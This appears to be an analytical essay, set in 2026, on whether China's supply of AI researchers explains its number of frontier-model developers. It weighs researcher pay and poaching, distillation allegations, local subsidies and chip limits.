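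The number of scientists returning to China has been rising across the sciences. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from Stanford's SCCEI, counts 31 who moved back in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. The strongest Chinese scientists in the United States also became slightly more likely to return than the rest. For 2026 the evidence is mostly individual cases. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counts more than a dozen very prominent scientists who left American posts for China in the first part of the year, but the count covers all subjects, and its latest example is a specialist in semiconductor quality control.

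Returnees therefore account for a small part of the growth in the number of researchers. Far more comes from people who take a first degree in China and stay. If returnees affect the number of contenders, it is because a few can found or lead one.

### People who have led a training run

Leading the pre-training of a large model takes knowledge that a good degree doesn't supply. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 2.788 million hours of chip time, equivalent to 2,000 chips running continuously for about 58 days. Before a run like this, someone has to choose the model's data, design and size based on much smaller experiments. During the run, they have to notice when the model stops improving as it should and decide whether to continue, change something or return to an earlier saved version. A bad decision can waste weeks of computation. DeepSeek reported that it never had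 to return to an earlier version while training V3.

People learn to train large models mostly by taking part in large training runs, and Chinese developers have enough chips for only a few. Some laboratories told Interconnected that they use three-fifths of their chips for research, one-fifth for pre-training and one-fifth for post-training. The chip shortage thus limits the number of experienced people as well as the number of models.

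If eight contenders have each completed four large runs since 2023, and a different five people made the important decisions in each run, 160 people in China would have that experience. The number would be lower in practice because the same people lead one run after another. These inputs are guesses, but no plausible inputs would bring the total close to the 10,000 or so China-based authors at a single conference.

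Papers do little to identify these people. DeepSeek credited 197 authors on its V3 paper, including 30 who labelled data and 17 who worked on business and compliance. The R1 paper is more informative because it marks 18 of its 194 contributors as core. An earlier paper on a coding model marked four of 39 as core, and all four were also core contributors to R1. Zegart and Johnston take this as a sign of their long-term influence. But a "core contributor" could be someone who had the central idea behind a method and never managed a large run. The Key Team is no better as a list of leaders, since one member was also credited for labelling data.

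Citation counts have a different weakness, which is that a junior engineer on the R1 paper gains as many citations from it as the person who designed the training. The median for DeepSeek's authors rose from 249 to 681 between the two studies, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own papers. The comparison with OpenAI is hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI's o1 system card had a median of 338 citations per author, more than DeepSeek's 249 in 2025 but fewer than the Key Team's 501. Zegart and Johnston argue from such figures that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than the press assumed. The researchers were certainly better published, but publication records don't show how many of them had trained a large model before they joined DeepSeek.

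Conference papers are an even weaker guide. A student can get a paper into NeurIPS with an experiment on a few chips, and someone who has run ByteDance's largest training jobs for three years may have published nothing about them. More than one laboratory told Interconnected that looking for ideas at conferences had become a waste of time because review is too slow to keep up with the field.

The talent-scarcity argument is weak if "top researchers" means everyone a contender needs to employ. About half of DeepSeek's authors built models near the frontier without having worked or studied outside China, and other developers are filling their teams with students. The argument is stronger if it refers only to people who have led a large training run, but that group is growing because student interns work on real models from the start. A student who joined a laboratory in 2024 could have helped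 with several generations of a model by the end of 2026 and be ready to lead the next one, if the laboratory has the chips.

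## How do the developers compete for the same researchers?

Chinese developers offer experienced researchers two or three times their current pay, teams of their own and sometimes money to start a company. These offers are a second test of whether top researchers are scarce. If many people could lead the training of a large model, a developer that lost one could hire another at the usual salary, and pay would not rise sharply. Pay has risen sharply, although most of the figures come from recruiters, who benefit when employers believe talent is scarce.

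### Pay from interns to team leaders

The fullest account of pay is 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a September 2026 article from the AI channel of the business news outlet 36Kr. It describes five tiers:

| Tier | Package | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers | Can exceed 100 million yuan a year | A few in each company's model team |
| Stars known across the industry | More than 10 million yuan a year | 10 to 20 at each large company |
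| Top new graduates | 5 million yuan a year or more | Several dozen at each company |
| Front-line researchers | 2 to 3 million yuan a year | The largest group |
| Doctoral interns in core areas | 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day | No estimate |

Pay has risen fast in the lower tiers. An ordinary front-line researcher now expects at least 2 million yuan a year, double the figure a year ago. Doctoral interns earned about 10,000 yuan a month on average two years ago. Those doing the most sought-after work at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba now earn 5,000 yuan a day, or 105,000 yuan in a month of 21 working days. That is about ten times as much, but the like-for-like rise is probably smaller because the earlier figure is an average.

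Pay for core staff jumped in late 2025. Allen, the recruiter who counted about a dozen companies still investing heavily in pre-training, told Tech Planet that he once filled a core job at a leading start-up for 4 million yuan a year, which was a lot at the time. Then a large company began offering core staff at the leading model developers triple their pay. One start-up responded by raising its core staff's pay to around 10 million yuan. Allen now thinks a core DeepSeek researcher who sought other offers could get 20 million.

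Much of this money is not cash. A doctoral candidate who joined ByteDance in 2026 told 36Kr that his package of 6 million yuan included stock options and bonuses. Options make the largest packages hard to verify. Guo Daya, a core author of DeepSeek's R1 paper, moved to ByteDance in spring 2026. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, relayed a Chinese press report that his pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his options. Li Liang, a vice president at ByteDance's Douyin Group, denied that Guo had a salary of nearly 100 million yuan. According to Yicai Global (2026), he said that everyone hired by Seed, ByteDance's foundation-model team, gets cash plus options that vest over four years. That rules out a special deal for Guo, but Li did not say what the options might be worth.

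Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* reports that a Chinese robotics start-up advertised a salary of $18 million for a chief scientist. Such an advertisement also brings publicity, so it is weak evidence of what companies usually pay.

### How many people can lead pre-training?

A headhunter whom 智能涌现 calls York said that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training. Headhunters have an interest in giving a low number, because clients who believe in a shortage will pay more and headhunters' fees usually rise with salaries.

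The best check on the scarcity claim comes from an employer, since employers would rather the pool were large. A member of ByteDance's human resources staff told 36Kr that when the company began systematically pursuing core researchers in 2024, it had a few hundred targets at most. That list is now two years old. It also covered core researchers in general, so the number who could lead pre-training was presumably smaller.

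The pay tiers give a similar total of 80 to 240 people, if each of the eight to twelve serious contenders has 10 to 20 people earning more than 10 million yuan. A count based on training runs, with guessed inputs, gave about 160. None of these figures is reliable, and the pay tiers also come partly from a headhunter, but they all fall in the low hundreds. York's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but probably not by a factor of ten.

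Analysts who don't sell recruitment services also say a narrow group of researchers is in short supply. In ChinaTechNews' *China's AI Talent Race* (2026), an expert at the consultancy Eurasia Group said that demand for researchers with exceptional mathematical and algorithmic skill far exceeds supply. Recent graduates who can work with established models have much less market value. An analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit called the huge pay packages outliers.

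Some recruiters have described weaker demand for some candidates, though saying so does not help their business. *AI人才3次大迁徙* (徐, 2026) reports that one of them, Zhao Jie, estimated that demand for pre-training staff had fallen 30 to 40 per cent from its peak. Allen, another recruiter, said that companies used to make offers to candidates he would score at 60 or 70 out of 100, but now pay only for those who score 80 or 90. Rising pay at the top therefore does not mean that everyone who has worked on pre-training is in demand.

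Below the top tier, AI workers are plentiful. CnTechPost's *China tech giants spark fierce AI talent war with massive hiring drives* (2026) cites figures from the careers platform Maimai, which found about 12 times as many AI job openings in January and February 2026 as a year earlier. The average AI job paid 60,738 yuan a month, or about 730,000 yuan a year. That is only 26 per cent more than the average for new-economy jobs, and less than a tenth of what the industry's stars earn. If AI workers in general were as scarce as people who can lead pre-training, such a surge in openings should have produced a much larger premium. In the same season, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent together offered more than 22,000 internships, though not all of these were in AI.

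The interns paid 5,000 yuan a day look like an exception to this abundance. An analyst at Hutong Research told ChinaTechNews that companies are recruiting earlier because they fear missing someone exceptional, even though they can't yet tell how able each candidate is. If that is right, a developer pays an intern partly for the chance that he or she will become one of the few hundred.

### Three waves of departures

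Baidu was the first to lose researchers to its rivals. It launched its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, before its main Chinese competitors, with a core algorithm team of about 100 people. According to 徐, the word "Ernie" on a CV was enough to start a bidding war, and one person might get offers of 2, 3 and 5 million yuan from three companies. Baichuan recruited a good part of its first core team from Baidu, and StepFun took engineers who knew how to run large groups of chips. In October 2023, Robin Li announced that Baidu would focus on applications. Zhao, a headhunter, estimates that 70 to 80 per cent of Baidu's pre-training staff then left for other internet companies and the AI tigers. The figure is a guess, but a loss on that scale would help explain why Baidu is now a borderline contender despite its early start.

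The second wave came from the weaker start-ups. In early 2025 Baichuan turned to medicine, and 01.AI moved most of its training staff into a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business. Co-founders left both companies, and many of their pre-training staff went to ByteDance and Tencent. Losing senior people may have been one reason the start-ups retreated, since 01.AI's co-founder Huang Wenhao had already joined ByteDance in 2024, according to South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*.

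Since then the strongest developers have been recruiting from one another. About 70 technical employees left Seed in the year to April 2026, and nearly 30 of them went to Tencent to work on AI infrastructure and data systems, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance's Seed team loses 70 staff*. They included Feng Jiashi, who had led Seed's basic research on computer vision and now runs a team at Tencent working on models that handle both images and text. TechNode's *Tencent hires multiple core engineers from ByteDance's Seed AI team* (2026) linked the hiring to Tencent's next Hunyuan model. Allen cautioned that ByteDance has a very large AI staff, so even normal turnover would produce many departures. Tencent also has trouble keeping people. Pang Tianyu, Hunyuan's chief research scientist, resigned in November 2026 after less than nine months.

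Alibaba lost fewer people, but they were more senior. Lin Junyang, who had led the Qwen project since 2022, announced his resignation on 4 March 2026, and Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, left as well. Hui Binyuan, who worked on coding models, had left in January, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba's AI model chief resigns* (2026). KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* reported an investor's comment to 36Kr that Qwen could fall behind by six months to a year if the whole group left. Six months later, Alibaba was still among the leading Chinese developers, though it might have done better with Lin.

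DeepSeek has kept nearly all of its people. Of the nearly 300 contributors to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, ten (about 3 per cent) are former employees, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*. That count would not include anyone who left before work on V4 began. Some of those who left were important, including Guo and Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first language model, whom Tencent hired in late 2025, according to LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4*.

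Allen describes Moonshot as similarly stable. Core staff at both companies stay partly because they already hold valuable options and would gain little by moving to a similar job. Many young researchers also care more about having worked on a leading model than about this year's pay. A developer whose models do well therefore finds it easier to keep the people who made them.

### How a hire carries a recipe to a rival

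Chinese researchers call the full set of choices behind a model its "recipe": its size, the mix of data, the order of training and the tricks that make it work. Developers publish much of this. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, reports that DeepSeek trained the model on 45 trillion tokens, with seven tokens of plain text for every token of material that included images. It also gives the learning rate, which controls how much the model's parameters change at each step. DeepSeek kept the rate constant for most of the first 28 trillion tokens, then reduced it to a tenth of that by 40 trillion.

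Any competitor can copy these numbers, but they are less useful to one that doesn't know why DeepSeek chose them, what went into the data and which alternatives failed. DeepSeek attributes essentially all of the model's gains in post-training to better data and practice tasks, and none to new algorithms. Someone who helped build those tasks knows how to generate them, spot faulty ones and set their difficulty, and little of that knowledge fits in a technical report.

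Knowing which experiments failed is valuable because large experiments cost so much. 36Kr puts the computing cost of one full experiment at tens of millions of yuan, and sometimes more than 100 million. Suppose a developer is considering ten data mixes, and testing each at full scale would cost 20 million yuan. A recruit who remembers eight of them failing at a previous employer can save the developer up to 160 million yuan without bringing any files. That is far more than even a salary of 10 million yuan.

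Developers can gain some of this knowledge from candidates they never hire. 智能涌现 reports that some candidates describe their team's methods in interviews, and that interviews are the most frequent channel for leaks of technical detail. The candidate's employer can still use those methods, but it loses the lead it had from being the only developer to know them.

The best-known case is Zhou Chang, who led pre-training at Alibaba for models that handle text, images and video. ByteDance hired him in 2024 for more than 10 million yuan a year. 36Kr credits him with rapid progress there that became the basis for Seedance, ByteDance's popular video generator. In 2026 a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 joined Moonshot and worked on post-training for coding agents, which was one of Zhipu's strengths. Moonshot's Kimi K3 report lists him as an author.

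Both cases show that developers recruit people for exactly the skills in which a competitor is ahead. One insider told 36Kr that his company was copying ByteDance's data operation by hiring its staff job by job, at double their pay. Neither case proves that the recruit closed the gap, though. ByteDance had far more money and chips than most of its rivals, and in early 2025 it also hired Wu Yonghui, a former research vice president at Google DeepMind, to run Seed's research. A large team built Kimi K3.

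### How developers try to keep people

ByteDance has gone furthest to keep its staff. In late 2025 it increased its budget for bonuses by 35 per cent and its budget for pay rises by 150 per cent. It also introduced job grades with higher pay ceilings, because the best-paid researchers no longer fitted into the old ones. Deep News' *ByteDance's Seed Division Issues Million-Level Stock Options* (2025) reported that a few months earlier the company had granted Seed's technical staff 90,000 to 130,000 stock options each per month for an expected 18 months, a total of between 1.6 and 2.3 million each.

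Seed's employees can also take their annual bonuses in "Doubao shares", which are tied to the AI business. According to Jiemian's *ByteDance AI staff can opt to receive bonuses in "Doubao shares"*, the scheme protects their returns from weaker results elsewhere in the company. People still left for Tencent despite these measures, but nobody knows how many more would have left without them.

An employee told 36Kr that ByteDance's Seed also keeps two teams of similar ability in some core research areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires everyone on the other. This protects ByteDance but worsens the shortage for other developers, because the company employs more of these scarce researchers than its projects need.

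Assigning several teams to the same project can also drive people out. Alibaba does this with important projects, and an insider told Yicai that the resulting rivalry was closely tied to Lin's resignation. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) reports that Lin had been competing with a group under the AI scholar Steven Hoi before he left.

To recruit graduates quickly, one AI company pays a signing bonus of three months' salary if they start within a week, two months' salary if they start within two weeks, and nothing if they start after three weeks. This leaves graduates little time to collect other offers. A start-up in Shanghai won over a doctoral student by arranging a university post. Tencent offers control, and has put researchers from Silicon Valley, such as Yao Shunyu, in charge of whole teams on arrival.

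The Chinese government has also restricted foreign travel for AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Semafor. The restrictions may make it harder for American companies to recruit these employees, but they do not stop them from moving to a competitor in Beijing.

### Paying a rival's staff to start companies

Some developers try to weaken a competitor even when they cannot hire its people. An employee of one large company told 智能涌现 that the company had listed the ten most important people at a rival and was trying to recruit each of them. If any of them declined, the company encouraged them to start their own businesses and offered to help find investors.

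Venture capitalists also approach ByteDance employees who have not yet resigned, assemble a team for them and find their first funding, a practice known as investing in "round minus one". One investor said that stock options can keep people who might join a competitor but not those who really want to found a company. Human resources departments mind losing founders less, because a founder is not strengthening a direct competitor.

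This kind of poaching creates new companies instead of just moving researchers between existing ones, but it has produced few new contenders. According to Tech Planet, most of the recent founders have avoided general-purpose models and gone into specialised fields such as agents, robotics and drug discovery. Lin's new company, Pragmatik Labs, builds agents. This poaching may even reduce the number of people available for pre-training, because a founder who leaves a model team for robotics takes that experience out of the field.

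Judging by the labour market, the few hundred people who can direct a large training run are in short supply, but there are plenty of candidates for the jobs below them. A developer that hires one of the few hundred cannot expect a lasting advantage, because other staff will leave and take what they have learned to their next employer. That may be why pay at the top kept rising while the number of pre-training jobs fell.

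## Did the supply of researchers produce the crowd?

China probably could not have had eight or so serious contenders without its large supply of researchers. That supply explains much less about the hundred models announced in 2023, which owed more to open-weight models, imitation, eager investors and local subsidies. Access to chips and money then helped determine which developers could keep going.

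### What limits the number of contenders

A contender needs people, chips and money. In a simple model, a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another, so the number of contenders *N* cannot exceed the smallest of three ratios:

N ≤ min(T/t, C/c, K/k)

*T*, *C* and *K* are the country's supplies of researchers, compute and capital, and *t*, *c* and *k* are the amounts one contender needs. Economists call the input with the smallest ratio of supply to need the binding constraint.

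Applying the model to China requires separate figures for able researchers and for people who can lead pre-training. A headhunter put the number of training leaders at about 200, enough for 13 contenders if each needs 15. MiniMax spent $297 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to 卜 in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%*. That is about $600 million a year, a fair guess at the cost of staying in the contest.

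| Input | Supply in China | Need per contender | Contenders allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able researchers | About 10,400 (authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference) | About 300 | 34 |
| Training leaders | About 200 | About 15 | 13 |
| Money | $23.4 billion in planned 2026 procurement at ByteDance alone | About $600 million a year | 39 or more |
| Compute | No reliable total | Rising every year | Unknown |

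The smallest known limit is 13 companies, close to the dozen or so that could still afford heavy pre-training in late 2026. Taken at face value, the calculation supports the talent-scarcity argument. On this reading, China has about a dozen such companies because it has about 200 people who can lead their training.

### Why the match proves little

The figure of 15 leaders per company is an assumption, the midpoint of the 10 to 20 highly paid stars that each large company is said to employ. The limit would be 20 contenders if each company needed 10 leaders, and 10 contenders if each needed 20. The headhunter's estimate could also be wrong by a factor of two. Together, these uncertainties give a limit of anywhere from 5 to 40 contenders, so almost any count of Chinese developers would have seemed to fit.

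The calculation may also be circular. A headhunter estimates the number of training leaders by thinking of the people who hold such jobs, and the number of jobs depends on how many companies are training large models. Suppose a chip shortage had limited China to six contenders with 15 leaders each. The headhunter would have counted about 90 leaders, and dividing by 15 would have given six, even though the limit was chips rather than talent.

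Compute also affects the supply of leaders directly, because people learn to run large training jobs by working on them. Suppose eight contenders each complete two large runs a year, and each run gives two people their first experience of making the important decisions. That would add 32 leaders a year, or 16 per cent of the present 200. If a chip shortage halved the number of runs, they would produce only 16 new leaders a year. An apparent shortage of talent could therefore result from an earlier shortage of chips.

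### Founders and small teams

The better evidence for the role of talent comes from the companies' founders. Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China’s Surprising AI Leap* (2026) credits a university laboratory with nurturing the computer scientists now chasing Anthropic and OpenAI. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of Zhipu, taught Moonshot's Yang Zhilin there more than a decade ago, so two of the eight contenders can be traced partly to the same lab.

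Yang also had other choices, including possible postdoctoral posts at Stanford and MIT. He had finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in four years, about two fewer than usual. His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, recalled that Yang felt he would regret it for the rest of his life if he didn't try to start a company, The Straits Times reports. Moonshot would probably not exist in its present form if he had stayed in America.

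The founders of the other well-known start-ups had similarly strong backgrounds:

| Developer | Founder | Earlier career | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin | Tsinghua; Carnegie Mellon doctorate | Contender |
| Zhipu | Tang Jie | Tsinghua professor | Contender |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | SenseTime | Contender |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Zhejiang University; hedge fund | Contender |
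| StepFun | Jiang Daxin | Microsoft | Borderline |
| Baichuan | Wang Xiaochuan | Tsinghua; founder of the search company Sogou | Turned to medicine |
| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee | Carnegie Mellon doctorate; head of Google China | Mainly uses DeepSeek's models |

The table also shows the limits of the explanation. Lee has a doctorate from the same university as Yang, and Wang studied at the university where Tang teaches. Lee and Wang could both attract good people, but their companies stopped trying to build leading general-purpose models. Lee's company, 01.AI, still had most of its training staff when it stopped. This is evidence against the claim that the supply of researchers determines the number of developers.

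The successful start-ups needed few people compared with OpenAI and Google, which employ thousands. MiniMax had fewer than 400 employees when it prepared to list its shares in late 2025, and Zhipu had fewer than 900. Moonshot had about 300 around then. These totals include sales and administrative staff, so the research teams were smaller.

Small teams could mean that their members were exceptionally good, which would favour the talent-scarcity argument. They could also mean that catching up takes fewer people than leading, because followers know which methods work. If so, a country would not need an unusual supply of talent to produce several contenders. The Hoover Institution found that about half of DeepSeek's authors had never worked or studied outside China, which is consistent with either explanation.

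### What newcomers could copy

A newcomer can copy a great deal from what other developers publish. With published weights alone, developers could announce a hundred models. Weights are less useful to a developer trying to compete with the leaders, but it can still copy published methods. Moonshot, for instance, gave its 2025 model Kimi K2 much the same architecture as DeepSeek's V3, so it did not need to repeat all the experiments that had led DeepSeek to that design.

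Each developer needs fewer researchers when it can copy others' methods. If one team solves a problem and publishes the answer, seven others can use it, and their own researchers can work on something else. Developers have also gained methods by hiring rivals' staff, but a person can work for only one company at a time.

Distillation goes further, since a "student" model can learn from a "teacher" whose weights and methods are secret. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model to make 10,750 training examples. They then used these examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

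Distillation replaces some skilled labour as well as some compute, because specialists would otherwise have had to write thousands of worked solutions to hard problems. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that with distillation, a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it again.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models for distillation since at least late 2024. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

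China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, point out that the advisory offered no evidence. They write for the state-run newspaper Global Times, but the advisory does make specific claims without showing how the agencies know they are true.

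Some of its details also look wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek had released both R1 and V3 by January 2025, but GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not within the dates the agencies give.

Even so, there is little doubt that Chinese developers distil American models. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. The disagreement is over how much distillation matters, and each side had a reason to favour its own answer. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said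 it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Judging by the quantities of data involved, distillation seems to matter mainly in post-training. Ten billion tokens of distilled text would be about 0.02 per cent of the 45 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V4.1-Flash, so a developer still has to find nearly all of its pre-training data elsewhere and pay for the computation. In post-training, a few thousand good examples can noticeably change how a model handles a task.

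A recent delay suggests that distillation matters. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation. One anonymous account is weak evidence, but if distillation were unimportant, blocking it should not delay a model.

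Distillation is less convincing as an explanation for the number of contenders. The agencies did not name ByteDance, Tencent or Xiaomi among the six, so either these three of the eight contenders managed without large distillation campaigns or the agencies failed to detect their campaigns. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also beat every American model on one coding test, which would be surprising if it had only learned to imitate other models. Distillation probably brought Chinese models closer to the frontier and made it cheaper to stay close, but it did not remove the need for good researchers.

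### Investors and local governments

A contender needs far more money than most start-ups can earn. MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $117 million, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, but its adjusted loss, which leaves out items such as share-based pay, reportedly more than doubled to $293 million. The $619 million that MiniMax raised by listing in Hong Kong would cover losses at that rate for only about 13 months.

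China has enough capital in total for many more companies of MiniMax's size, but start-ups have difficulty getting it. Large companies have helped by investing in their competitors. Tencent and the battery maker CATL backed DeepSeek's latest funding round, according to Griessel. Alibaba had earlier bought stakes in Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan. An investor that can't tell which laboratory will succeed has reason to support several, and this keeps more of them in business than customers' payments alone would.

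Capital and talent are hard to separate here because investors fund people with good records, and a large supply of such people gives investors more companies to back. But the retreat of Baichuan and 01.AI shows that a founder's reputation does not secure funding indefinitely. Xiaomi and Meituan, which had their own money, could hire researchers already working in the field.

Local governments have also paid companies to build models. Qian found that Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its maximum reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. Dozens of cities in China's five leading AI provinces offer one-time payments of 500,000 to 5 million yuan for each model filed with the regulator. Several governments offer vouchers that reduce the cost of computing.

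Such rewards are large enough to attract a small developer. Xuhui's highest payment would have covered the roughly $535,000 that MiniMax spent on rented computing to train its M1 model. Some companies probably filed models they would not otherwise have built, or moved an existing project to a city that paid for it.

The money would make little difference to a contender. MiniMax spent about $1.6 million a day on research and development in the first half of 2026, so 5 million yuan would have covered less than half a day. Hangzhou offers up to 50 million yuan, which would have covered a little over four days. To qualify for Hangzhou's money, a developer must train a foundation model on at least 10 billion tokens. Tencent used 200 times as many for its first Hunyuan model in 2023, so a project could qualify while remaining far from the frontier.

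The geography of the filings fits this interpretation. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for more than 80 per cent of the models in the registry. All eight contenders have their headquarters in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen or Hangzhou. Jiangsu has produced many filings but no contender. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of subsidies from that of talent, because the places with the most public money also tend to have the most researchers.

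Larger public investments may matter more than filing rewards. According to Lin, Anhui province's AI plan gives regional competition as the reason for its investments. A state investor that wants a local champion may keep funding a company after a private investor would have stopped. That could help a struggling developer survive, but funding alone can't give it the expertise to train a competitive model.

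### Chips

Chinese developers partly got round American export controls by renting chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba. On 19 November 2026, a new US rule began requiring a licence for large-scale remote access of this kind.

The rule is close to an experiment because it removes compute but leaves the researchers in place. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company said it expected the interval to stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. If the same staff can produce only half as many major models, chips are limiting Moonshot more than people are. This is a forecast from unnamed sources, and it assumes a complete loss of access, which the rule may not cause.

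Zhipu expected problems too. It designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters and had hoped to finish training it by the end of the year, but the restrictions could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

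If that is right, Zhipu's researchers have partly made up for its lack of chips, which the simple model does not allow for. Good researchers can reduce *c*, the amount of compute each contender needs. If a country has enough chips for eight contenders and better methods reduce the requirement by a third, it has enough for 12. Moonshot may be another example, since Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American systems with comparatively limited computing resources. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) also reports allegations that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware for the model, so the company may have had better chips than it appeared to.

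Savings of this kind have to keep pace with the computation a competitive model requires, which rose about twelvefold between Tencent's first Hunyuan model and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max two years later. If the compute available to Chinese developers had grown only sixfold in that time, it would have supported half as many contenders, however many researchers had graduated.

The standard for counting as a contender matters even more. If eight Chinese developers each trained one model on the scale of Qwen3-Max, together they would use about a quarter of the compute xAI used to train Grok 4. China has several contenders partly because a developer can stay within several months of the frontier with much less compute than the American leaders use. If they had all needed to train at Grok 4's scale, a shortage of chips would probably have excluded most of them long before a shortage of researchers could.

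### What the timing suggests

China already had the researchers before the rush to build models in 2023. Its share of NeurIPS authors had more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. Zhipu and MiniMax already existed, as did about half of the models that CCID Consulting counted in mid-2023. Researchers had therefore produced a good number of models, but not a "battle of a hundred models". The sudden rush came after companies and investors had seen from ChatGPT that there was a product worth copying.

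A second burst of activity followed DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. According to Qian, new models in the registry surged about six months later. Since the review of a new model usually takes two to five months, many developers must have finished their models within one to four months of R1's release. No country can educate a new group of researchers that quickly. Existing teams were more likely responding to a famous rival whose weights and methods were free to use.

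Talent could still have played an important role. A supply of researchers that grows slowly can let a country respond quickly when an opportunity appears. ChatGPT prompted many companies to start in 2023, but they could do so only because they could find people to hire.

Later events are harder to reconcile with the idea that researchers were in short supply. China's share of NeurIPS authors kept rising after 2022, and the conference itself grew. If a lack of able researchers had been limiting the number of contenders, that number should have risen too. Instead, two of the AI tigers dropped out, and the main newcomers were established companies.

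Training leaders could still have been scarce throughout, since conference papers provide little evidence about them. But one recruiter estimates that demand for pre-training staff has fallen well below its peak. A company held back only by a lack of suitable people should be trying to hire more of them. Falling demand suggests that some companies no longer had the money or chips to employ them, though it could also reflect a shift of effort towards post-training.

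### Other crowded Chinese industries

Chinese companies have crowded into new industries many times. Around 2010 they copied the American website Groupon, which sold discounts to groups of buyers, and by 2011 China had about 5,000 such sites. The press called the competition the "thousand Groupon war". Meituan, one of the few survivors, went on to dominate food delivery and now trains the LongCat models.

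Electric cars followed a similar course. China had about 500 registered makers in 2019 and about 100 four years later. Its companies now account for more than 80 per cent of the world's solar manufacturing capacity, and have more than once built so many factories that prices fell below the cost of production.

None of these industries relied on elite AI researchers. Each had a product that others had already shown to work, a very large home market and investors afraid of missing the next success. In electric cars and solar panels, local governments also wanted a champion of their own. All of these conditions applied to language models in 2023, so a hundred or more developers would probably have appeared even if China's AI researchers had been no better than average.

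The comparison with electric cars and solar panels is weaker for the contenders. Those industries also needed skilled people, though with different skills, and China had many battery engineers and solar manufacturing specialists. Many companies can also sell an adequate car or solar panel at a profit, but an adequate language model has to compete with better ones that people can download for free.

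Generous public money and enthusiastic local governments have not been enough to give China a crowd of advanced chip makers like its crowd of AI developers. Only one Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, has come close to the leading edge. HSMC, a company in Wuhan, announced an investment of more than 100 billion yuan and collapsed before it had produced any chips commercially. Foreign restrictions on equipment are part of the reason China has so few advanced chip makers. The know-how is also much harder to acquire than the methods behind a language model, which developers publish and new employees bring with them.

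### Was talent necessary or sufficient?

The open-weight models, research papers and American chatbots that helped Chinese developers were available in dozens of other countries. Many of those countries are rich, and some can buy Nvidia's best chips freely. Yet no country apart from the United States and China has anything like eight developers near the frontier. Technology that everyone can copy does not explain that difference. A large supply of people able to use it helps explain it, but so do China's huge home market and big internet companies, so the comparison does not isolate talent. Still, the comparison makes it very likely that China needed a deep supply of researchers to have so many contenders.

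The supply of researchers was not enough to produce the crowd. 01.AI gave up despite having experienced researchers, and Moonshot expects to slow down if it loses access to chips, regardless of who works there. The hundred or more organisations that only announced a model did not need elite researchers, because a few competent engineers could adapt a model that someone else had trained.

The talent-scarcity argument is therefore right that a country with very few researchers would have few contenders, but wrong that more researchers will always bring more contenders. Past a certain point, more researchers help only if they can get chips and money or find ways to work with less. It is less clear whether a shortage of training leaders or of chips limited the number of contenders in China by late 2026. The new rule on remote access should provide better evidence. If contenders drop out in 2027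 with their teams still in place, the shortage of chips will be the more likely cause.

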